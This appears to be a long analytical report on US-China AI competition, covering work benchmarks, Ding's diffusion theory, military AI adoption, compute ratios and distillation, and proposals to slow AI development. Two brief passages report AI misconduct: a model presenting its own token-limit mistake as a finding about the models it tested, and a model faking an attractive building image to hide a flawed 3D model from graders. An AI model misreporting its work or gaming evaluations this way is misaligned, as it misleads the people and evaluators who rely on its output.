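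Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those newer models averaged 82 and 65 percent respectively. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that the two nevertheless match on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

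Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model saves 65 percent of the labour. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have left an employee who relied on the report worse off than one who started from scratch.

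The 17-point gap comes from a small test at one organisation. If the November round also had 11 tasks, a 100-point difference on two of them would be enough to produce it. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered, so the averages understate how much of the office's work AI can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI had kept the task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100 on it, an average of 65 over 11 tasks would have become 68 over 12.

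Another work test ranks the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from results in its own field than from either test's average.

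### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on 240 projects that clients paid for, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, so a model gets no credit for work that is almost as good.

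Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these rates for November 2026. The last column converts them into projects, assuming that the evaluators judged all 240.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one completed project, which is not a meaningful difference. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as either. Anthropic's table has no figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't be used to confirm the gap that Hong found.

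The best rate was only 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Some of the increase since then comes from the stronger scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety paired with newer models. Every project also counts equally toward the rate, whatever its price. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, reports that the first leader, an agent called Manus, earned $1,720. That is 1.2 percent of the available money for 2.5 percent of the projects, so Manus must have succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones.

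Human grading is slow and expensive, so the team tried AI judges instead, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The judges ranked the models in the right order but put GPT-5.5's rate almost three times too high and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A judge could discover the flaws only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are bad at.

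The scoring method can also change the ranking. On AA-Briefcase, an office-work test included in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 66.1 percent to 61.2 percent when graders use a rubric. On the test's Elo rating, the chess-style scale that Arena also uses, Opus 5.5 leads 1,800 to 1,785.

None of these tests measures whether customers can get the model when they need it. The evaluators had judged only 218 projects by Fable 5 when the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic has since restored access, but Fable 5.2 still passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, to prevent misuse. A biologist with an ordinary account may therefore get much weaker help than the scores suggest. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most office jobs, because the client has already written down what to do and supplied the files.

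### Ding's case for diffusion

Countries can also be better at inventing a technology than at using it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes *innovation capacity*, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from *diffusion capacity*, the ability to spread and adopt them throughout an economy. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding argues that estimates of technological leadership should give more weight to diffusion.

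The argument applies to *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity, which can raise productivity in almost every industry, but only after firms reorganise their work around them. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but by Ding's account the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and its colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. The Soviet Union later had excellent scientists, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods.

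Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, applied this distinction to China using indicators from the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking of countries. China's average rank was about 14th on the innovation indicators and about 47th on the diffusion indicators. For AI, Ding also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This count is meant to show how widely a country can train competent engineers. But it gives a small college with one such researcher the same weight as Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has many, and doesn't measure how many students each university teaches.

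These figures also date from before most companies had tried generative AI. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a podcast interview with Ding, raises the possibility that China's large technology companies and enthusiasm for open source are closing the gap. A Chinese factory can download a good open-weight model for free, but it still needs someone who can connect the model to its machines and records.

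The review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the book in which Ding sets out his full theory. Daniel Drezner calls it an "apolitical theory of great-power transitions". Leaving out politics is a serious limitation when the theory is applied to AI, because governments can decide who gets to use the technology, as American limits on chip exports show.

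### Who uses AI more?

Surveys give very different estimates of how many businesses use AI, even within one country. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and about 17 percent said yes. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent of respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. The Census Bureau gives a small plumbing firm the same weight as a bank, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly from larger organisations.

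Comparing two countries therefore requires one survey that covers both. SAS, an American software company, surveyed 1,600 managers worldwide about generative AI in 2024. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI, largely from data that its own products collect. MacroPolo, a former American think tank, traced researchers who had papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots.

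| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 (SAS) | 65% | 83% |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it, 2024 (SAS) | 24% | 19% |
| Working-age people using AI, late 2025 (Microsoft) | About 28% | About 16% |
| Top fifth of AI researchers, by where they work, 2022 (MacroPolo) | 42% | 28% |
| Top 2 percent of AI researchers, by where they work, 2022 (MacroPolo) | 57% | 12% |
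| Top fifth of AI researchers, by where they took their first degree, 2022 (MacroPolo) | 18% | 47% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 |

The SAS figures suggest that more Chinese organisations had started using generative AI, but more American ones had made it part of their normal work. In Ding's theory, full implementation matters more than initial use. However, managers judged for themselves whether their organisations had fully implemented it, and their standards may differ between countries.

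Microsoft's estimate for China is probably too low, because Microsoft sees little of what happens in Chinese phone apps. China's official internet survey counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, about 43 percent of the population. Even on Microsoft's estimate, China has more users than America, since 16 percent of China's working-age people is roughly 160 million and 28 percent of America's is about 60 million. Neither estimate distinguishes a student who asks an occasional question from a programmer who runs agents all day and may get hundreds of times as much work out of AI.

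The figures for researchers depend on whether one counts where people studied or where they work. China educated nearly half of the top fifth, but many of them went abroad. They tend to stay there. The Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. But China is catching up. The share of the top fifth working there rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022.

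A headcount based on conference papers leaves out experience. It gives a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same weight as an engineer who has kept a training run going on 50,000 chips, and it may miss the engineer entirely, because leading companies now publish little of their best work. Experience abroad may also matter less than it used to. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers they traced had never left China to study or work.

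If Ding is right, the elite matters less than the much larger number of engineers who can install AI in a hospital or a warehouse. Nobody has a good comparable count of them. Analysts often use LinkedIn profiles to count skilled workers in other countries, but LinkedIn closed its last Chinese service in 2023.

China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as the United States. It also has roughly eight to ten times as many factory workers, so the two countries installed robots at similar rates per worker. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI, so driverless taxis are a better measure of AI at work. In late 2025 Waymo, the leading American company, was giving about 450,000 paid rides a week, compared with about 250,000 for China's Baidu.

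Government plans are weaker evidence than any of these figures. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent of their possible use by 2027. The target shows that adoption is a priority, but it also gives the local officials who have to meet it a reason to count a barely used chatbot as a success.

### Why armies adopt at different speeds

Armed forces find new technology especially hard to adopt, because they can't go bankrupt and can rarely test a new method in war. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that their success depends on two requirements. *Financial intensity* is how much money an innovation takes, which is lower if civilian industry already makes most of the technology. *Organisational capital* is how easily a force can change its structure, training and careers.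 Horowitz expected forces to have more of it if they define their task broadly, spend on experiments and are too young to have entrenched habits.

Aircraft carriers demand a lot of money and organisational change. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of them in the Second World War, and most navies never acquired a large carrier force. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some long-established armed groups never adopted it, because it didn't fit how they were organised.

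For much military AI, changing the organisation is probably harder than acquiring the model. A force can buy a commercial model cheaply, but it then has to move secret data onto shared networks, retrain its staff and decide when an officer may trust the output. China has shown it will reorganise. It created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and information operations in 2015, then dissolved it in 2024 and moved the work to new organisations. The second reorganisation could mean its army learns quickly, or that the first reform failed.

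### Military AI in service

The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It uses AI to pick out possible targets in images and other data, and shows them on a map where staff can plan strikes. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the most it can pay under the main contract to nearly $1.3 billion. At about the same time, the head of the agency that runs the targeting programme said Maven had more than 20,000 active users.

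Maven has also been used in exercises and combat. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps practised with it repeatedly in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2024 that about 20 people with the system could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That compares an exercise with a real war, and measures how fast a staff works rather than whether it chooses the right targets. An American official told Bloomberg that Maven helped find targets for over 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. So Maven clearly works and people use it, but those strikes were against militias that could do little to jam or deceive it.

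Other American evidence is weaker. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to about three million soldiers and civilian staff, and the Pentagon soon counted more than a million users. But opening an account takes no training, and many users probably use the service for routine paperwork.

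The Replicator programme shows how far a working force can fall short of what was announced. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats by August 2025, but it had only hundreds by then.

Information about China comes mostly from contracts and displays. A 2025 CSET study found 2,857 notices of AI-related military contract awards in 2023 and 2024. The notices show broad demand, and many of the suppliers were fairly new companies rather than traditional state arms makers. But a notice doesn't show whether the product arrived or any unit uses it. In February 2025, the state arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said drove itself using DeepSeek's model. China also paraded new drones and unmanned vehicles through Beijing that September, and its soldiers have brought armed robot dogs to exercises with Cambodia. None of this shows outsiders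 how the machines would work in combat.

China publishes no count of trained operators comparable to the one for Maven's users. CSET's Sam Bresnick read dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, weak networks and whether commanders could trust AI. They may have exaggerated these problems to get money to fix them, as experts everywhere do. The public evidence therefore puts the United States ahead in military AI that people use, but part of that apparent lead may reflect China's greater secrecy.

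### Can a better model make up for slow adoption?

Adoption matters less if one side has much stronger models. Suppose Countries A and B each have 100 firms, and each firm has 100 projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. A's model completes 41 percent of the projects it tries and B's completes 21 percent, but only 30 firms in A use AI, compared with 60 in B.

| | Projects tried | Projects completed | Cost of checking | Net gain |
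|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3,000 | 1,230 | 300 | 930 |
| Country B | 6,000 | 1,260 | 600 | 660 |

B completes slightly more projects than A because its wider adoption makes up for its weaker model. But somebody has to check every result, including the failures. If checking takes a tenth as much work as doing the project, A is well ahead. If firms could spot failures without any work, B would keep its lead.

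For some tasks, wider use of a weaker model can't help at all. If a model can't help break a code, giving it to a million people won't change that. In *AI #197*, Zvi discusses recent advances in cryptography that led American security agencies and large technology companies to urge a rapid move to codes that quantum computers can't break. Zvi thinks some new AI abilities could have had terrifying consequences if American firms' closed models had not been well ahead.

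Ding (2023) accepted a version of this point, telling the US Senate's intelligence committee that the diffusion argument was about long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. Kan and colleagues go further and leave industries such as government and real estate out of their test, because they expect the best models to matter most in a few fields, including cybersecurity, chip design and AI research. A country could lead in those fields while most of its firms hardly used AI.

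Better models may also make adoption easier. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task once a model reaches the human standard, which requires much less reorganisation than checking and fixing its mistakes. This is plausible for making charts but less so for work in a hospital or an army, where someone still has to give the model access to private records and take responsibility for what it does.

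A country's lead in AI models also has to last long enough for people to use it. A team of hackers can exploit a new model within days, so a six-month lead could be decisive for them. A factory that takes two years to reorganise its work will be able to choose from several better models before it finishes, whichever country was ahead when it began.

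## Why a sixteenfold compute lead appears as a six-month model lead

The leading American AI developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, but the best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind. If compute matters as much as developers in both countries think, the lag ought to be longer. In autumn 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how much longer it should be and what has shortened it.

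### The Institute's estimate

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP estimated the model lead that US compute should produce. IFP's ratio of 16 compares the top laboratories in each country and includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how model capabilities had risen with compute in the past, IFP concluded that a lead of that size should put the United States about 13 months ahead. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index for this step. The observed lag was about 6.5 months, half of what IFP expected.

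IFP attributes the missing half to distillation by Chinese developers. It estimates the size of the effect from the little evidence available, such as experiments in which DeepSeek trained other models on R1's outputs. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from the expected 13-month lag leaves exactly the observed lag. The result is almost too neat, since it leaves nothing for espionage, clever engineering or flawed tests to explain.

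It is also unclear what the sixteenfold figure measures. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, calls it a lead in training compute, while ChinaTalk calls it a lead in AI compute generally. Epoch AI counted chips by location and found that the United States had only about seven times as much compute as China, although that count covers whole countries and leaves out the chips China rents.

### Turning a ratio into months

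A simple formula shows how a ratio of chips can become a number of months. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g every year. A rival with a sixteenth of that compute is where the leader was when it, too, had a sixteenth of today's amount:

months = 12 × ln(16) / ln(g)

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, a sixteenfold lead amounts to about 21 months. But developers also find methods that get more out of each chip. If these add another factor of 2.6 a year, then g is 5 × 2.6 = 13, and the lead is about 13 months.

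These two answers describe different rivals. The rival 21 months behind has the chips and methods the leader had 21 months ago. The rival 13 months behind has just as few chips but uses today's methods. Keeping up with methods is therefore worth about eight months in this example, and the 13-month figure already includes that gain.

The growth rates are only illustrations. A factor of 13 is the rate needed to reproduce IFP's answer, so the match doesn't support IFP's figure. IFP started from the historical relation between compute and capability, not from an assumed growth rate. The factor of 5 is somewhat above OpenAI's recent growth. OpenAI's power capacity rose about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its compute rose about fourfold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher rule, that a tenfold lead in compute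 is worth one to two years. By that rule, a 16-fold lead is worth 14 to 29 months, so IFP's estimate of 13 months is slightly below the low end.

| Compute lead | Expected lag if g = 5 | Expected lag if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 7 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 21 months | 13 months |

The expected lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. A large error in the ratio therefore changes the expected lag fairly modestly, but it can greatly change how much is left to explain. If the right ratio is 7 and g is 13, the expected lag is nine months, and distillation has to account for less than three months instead of 6.5.

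### How distillation saves compute

To distil a model, a developer sends it millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is most useful when the stronger model's skills took a lot of compute to learn. American developers increasingly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries different ways to solve problems and is rewarded for the attempts that work. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. A rival that imitates the finished model can skip much of this trial and error.

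The best evidence that this works comes from DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. But DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American companies try to hide their models' reasoning from customers. One small model's mathematics score is also weak evidence about a 6.5-month lead at the frontier.

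There is better evidence that Chinese companies distil on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and 80,000 Hours puts Alibaba's share at more than 151 million in three months. CNAS (2026) points out two further benefits. The American company's chips generate the data, which leaves the Chinese developer's chips free for other work. And once one Chinese developer's model has acquired a skill, others can distil from it freely, so companies that never query Claude may also benefit.

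Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His claim is consistent with IFP's estimate but is hardly independent confirmation, because he has worked on AI policy at IFP.

### Other ways to lose six months

Copying published methods explains only part of the short lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a technique helps a developer with little compute catch up only if it helps that developer more than its rivals with more compute. If both get twice as much out of their chips, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. Copying keeps Chinese developers from falling further behind, which is why the lag in the example is 13 months rather than 21, but it doesn't explain why the lag is 6.5 months.

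ChinaTalk prefers the word *drafting*, from cycling, for everything a developer gains by following close behind another. American companies pay a premium for new training data and for reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice problems with a way to grade the answers. Sellers often offer the same material to others months later at a much lower price. A Chinese company that waits can spend the savings elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. If so, either the expected lag is longer than 13 months or the true lag is shorter than 6.5.

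Chinese engineers may also use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek is famous for this, and one of its inventions reduces the memory a model needs. But efficiency would explain the whole difference only if Chinese developers got about four times as much out of each unit of compute as American developers. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing because developers with more chips can run more experiments and American companies can adopt Chinese inventions. Efficiency probably explains a month or two at most. An advantage of 25 percent would be worth about one month at g = 13.

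Compute used to serve users could explain a little more. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute this way. If all American developers did the same and Chinese developers used only a quarter, a 16-fold lead in total compute would be a lead of about 10.7-fold in compute for building models, and the expected lag would fall from 13 months to 11. Even if Chinese developers had no users at all, the expected lag would still be just under ten months. If IFP's 16 already refers to training compute, this explanation does not apply.

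The tests may also understate the lag. Epoch AI's average of seven months is based on public release dates, and ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time that American companies hold models back before release. On private benchmarks, open models are eight to ten months behind. If the true lag is nine months, it is only four months short of the expected 13, and distillation has to be worth about 2.3 times as many chips instead of four times.

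The missing half is therefore probably smaller than IFP's figures suggest. Distillation is still the most likely single explanation, because only it clearly helps followers and not leaders. But an estimate of two to five months fits the evidence as well as 6.5 months does.

### The case against distillation

Some model developers think even that is too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest technical argument. Developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and the big gains come later, when the model does its own reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A company that only imitated Claude would miss those gains. Zyphra also distils, because getting data from models is much cheaper than getting it from human experts. But China has plenty of experts who could write the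 same material, so losing access to American models would raise costs without stopping progress.

This argument and the Hindustan Times' account differ on how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning passes to a model that only imitates the result. The DeepSeek experiment shows that a lot of it can pass to a small model. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on frontier models, where a good starting point might matter less, or might make further reinforcement learning affordable.

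Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A company with no training programme for some skill can gain a great deal from a little distilled data, while one that already has a good programme gains much less. China seems to have relied on distillation most in coding, where it is also closest to the United States. But coding is also where Chinese companies can most easily do their own reinforcement learning, because a computer can check code by running it, so this pattern is not clear support for IFP.

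Chinese companies also differ in how much they distil. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer visited most of the leading ones, objects to judging a whole country by the conduct of three accused companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because imitation could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake anyone. Graham Webster, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, insists that there is "real innovation going on" in Chinese models. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) asks governments to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

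A test of the dispute is now under way. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the lag should grow well beyond seven months during 2027 if IFP is right, and hardly change if the doubters are. But the United States tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so a chip shortage could also widen the lag. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has already delayed releases for lack of chips. ByteDance could provide a cleaner comparison, since the ban should leave it further behind its Chinese rivals if distillation matters a lot, although it also has far more compute than most of them, which could hide the effect.

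### Three purposes, three comparisons

The dispute so far has been about who can train the strongest model. A government may care more about running many AI agents, or about giving ordinary firms and military units a cheap model that is good enough.

| Purpose | Most suitable measure | Who leads | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the strongest model | Results on private tests now, and compute in one developer's large clusters for the next model | United States, by roughly 6 to 10 months | High on the order, moderate on the size |
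| Running many agents at once | Capacity for inference, including rented chips | United States, probably by 7 to 16 times | High on the order, low on the size |
| Equipping firms or forces cheaply | Cost of each usable result, including checking | China on price and openness, nobody clearly on results | Low |

Total national compute is a poor guide to the strength of a country's best model because it is divided among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* partly attributes the short lag to this division. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that limits on chips hurt a country's whole AI industry more than any one training run, so China can have a few excellent models despite a severe shortage. Large clusters are still harder for China to build. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200s might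 take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to coordinate.

A 16-fold lead in chips produces a lead of about a year in models when the chips are used for training, because each improvement takes several times more compute than the last. But 16 times as many chips can run about 16 times as many copies of the same model, so the lead in the number of agents stays about 16-fold. RAND made this point in 2025, when it estimated that the United States could deploy ten times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good.

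The range of 7 to 16 in the table assumes that American and Chinese models need the same compute for each task. If Chinese models needed half as much, the lead would be 3.5 to 8 times. On the other hand, agents need a lot of fast memory, and China can't make enough of it. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 have Chinese memory. The estimate would have to be very wrong for China to be ahead.

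China's best claim is on low cost. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are increasingly winning customers around the world because they charge less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programmes to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. Webster adds that some users need a good model they can run on their own machines without anyone's permission. An army that keeps its computers off the internet, for example, may be unable to use a closed American model at any price.

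A model that costs less per attempt can still cost more per success. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a better one costs $4 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If checking is free, each success costs $2.50 with the cheap model and $6.67 with the better one. If someone has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, each success costs $15 with either model. If checking costs more than that, the better model is cheaper per success.

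Prices can also be misleading when a company can't meet demand. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that DeepSeek's low price is irrelevant if the company lacks the compute to serve many customers, and that subsidies probably help keep the price low. Anyone with spare chips can run an open-weight model, so the shortage limits DeepSeek's business more than the model's use. But most of those chips are outside China. American companies can download Chinese models as easily as Chinese companies can, so an advantage in cheap models doesn't necessarily give China an advantage in using them.

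### How large a lead would permit slowing down

The size of the American lead became a practical question in late 2026, when some AI companies and researchers proposed *pacing*, or slowing the development of the most capable models to allow more time for safety and security work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that pacing in democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have" over China in particular. On this view, if the lead is 6.5 months, US companies could delay by up to 6.5 months before Chinese projects pulled ahead.

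Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Most policies seem to assume that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the real obstacle is anxiety, which people justify by citing Chinese advantages that matter little over the period of a slowdown. DeepSeek, for example, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, although people point to China's large pool of engineers as an advantage. If the required lead grows whenever someone thinks of another Chinese advantage, no lead will be large enough.

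Amodei's rule also treats China's speed as independent of America's. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) proposed in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that we ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what comes from China's own chips, people and data, and what comes from American sources, including smuggled chips and distillation. The part that comes from American models would grow more slowly if those models improved more slowly.

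ChinaTalk applies the same reasoning to two policies. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to copy, so the balance might hardly change. But this isn't really pacing, because it would not slow American research. Limiting the compute that American companies use for development would shorten their lead, but by less than one might think. In the example with g = 13, giving up half their compute would shorten a 13-month lead by about three months.

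The time China would need to catch up, which scaling01 calls the *forward-looking* gap, also differs from how far behind it is. IFP expects China's compute to grow about 1.9-fold, from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027. If Chinese methods also improve by a factor of 2.6 a year, China's effective compute grows about fivefold a year, compared with 13-fold for the leader in the earlier example. If distillation has already cut a 16-fold gap to the equivalent of fourfold, China is 6.5 months behind but would need about ten months to catch up, even if the frontier stopped advancing.

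That estimate is optimistic in assuming that China will keep dividing its chips among many companies. AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China gathers most of them into a single national project. If this quadrupled a developer's compute overnight, the developer would skip ten months of growth but would still need time to train a model. An American slowdown could give Beijing a reason to pool its chips.

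Many participants therefore want to lengthen the lead first. Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, thinks that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Twelve months is close to IFP's estimate of the lag without distillation. A 24-month lead is much harder to reach, because it requires 169 times as much compute at g = 13, and 25 times as much even at g = 5, where the rival's methods are also out of date.

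Zhang's reason for banning distillation at ByteDance suggests a risk in that plan. Companies that can no longer imitate American models may put more effort into original research. That would make them slower at first but less dependent on the American pace, so a slowdown would hold them back less.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want a longer lead, partly to give the United States more influence in negotiations. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they would prepare for it now but begin only if AI research became automated enough to pose severe risks. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that a slowdown requires serious work to get China to show similar restraint. If China agreed, the size of the lead would matter less than whether each side could check what the other was training.
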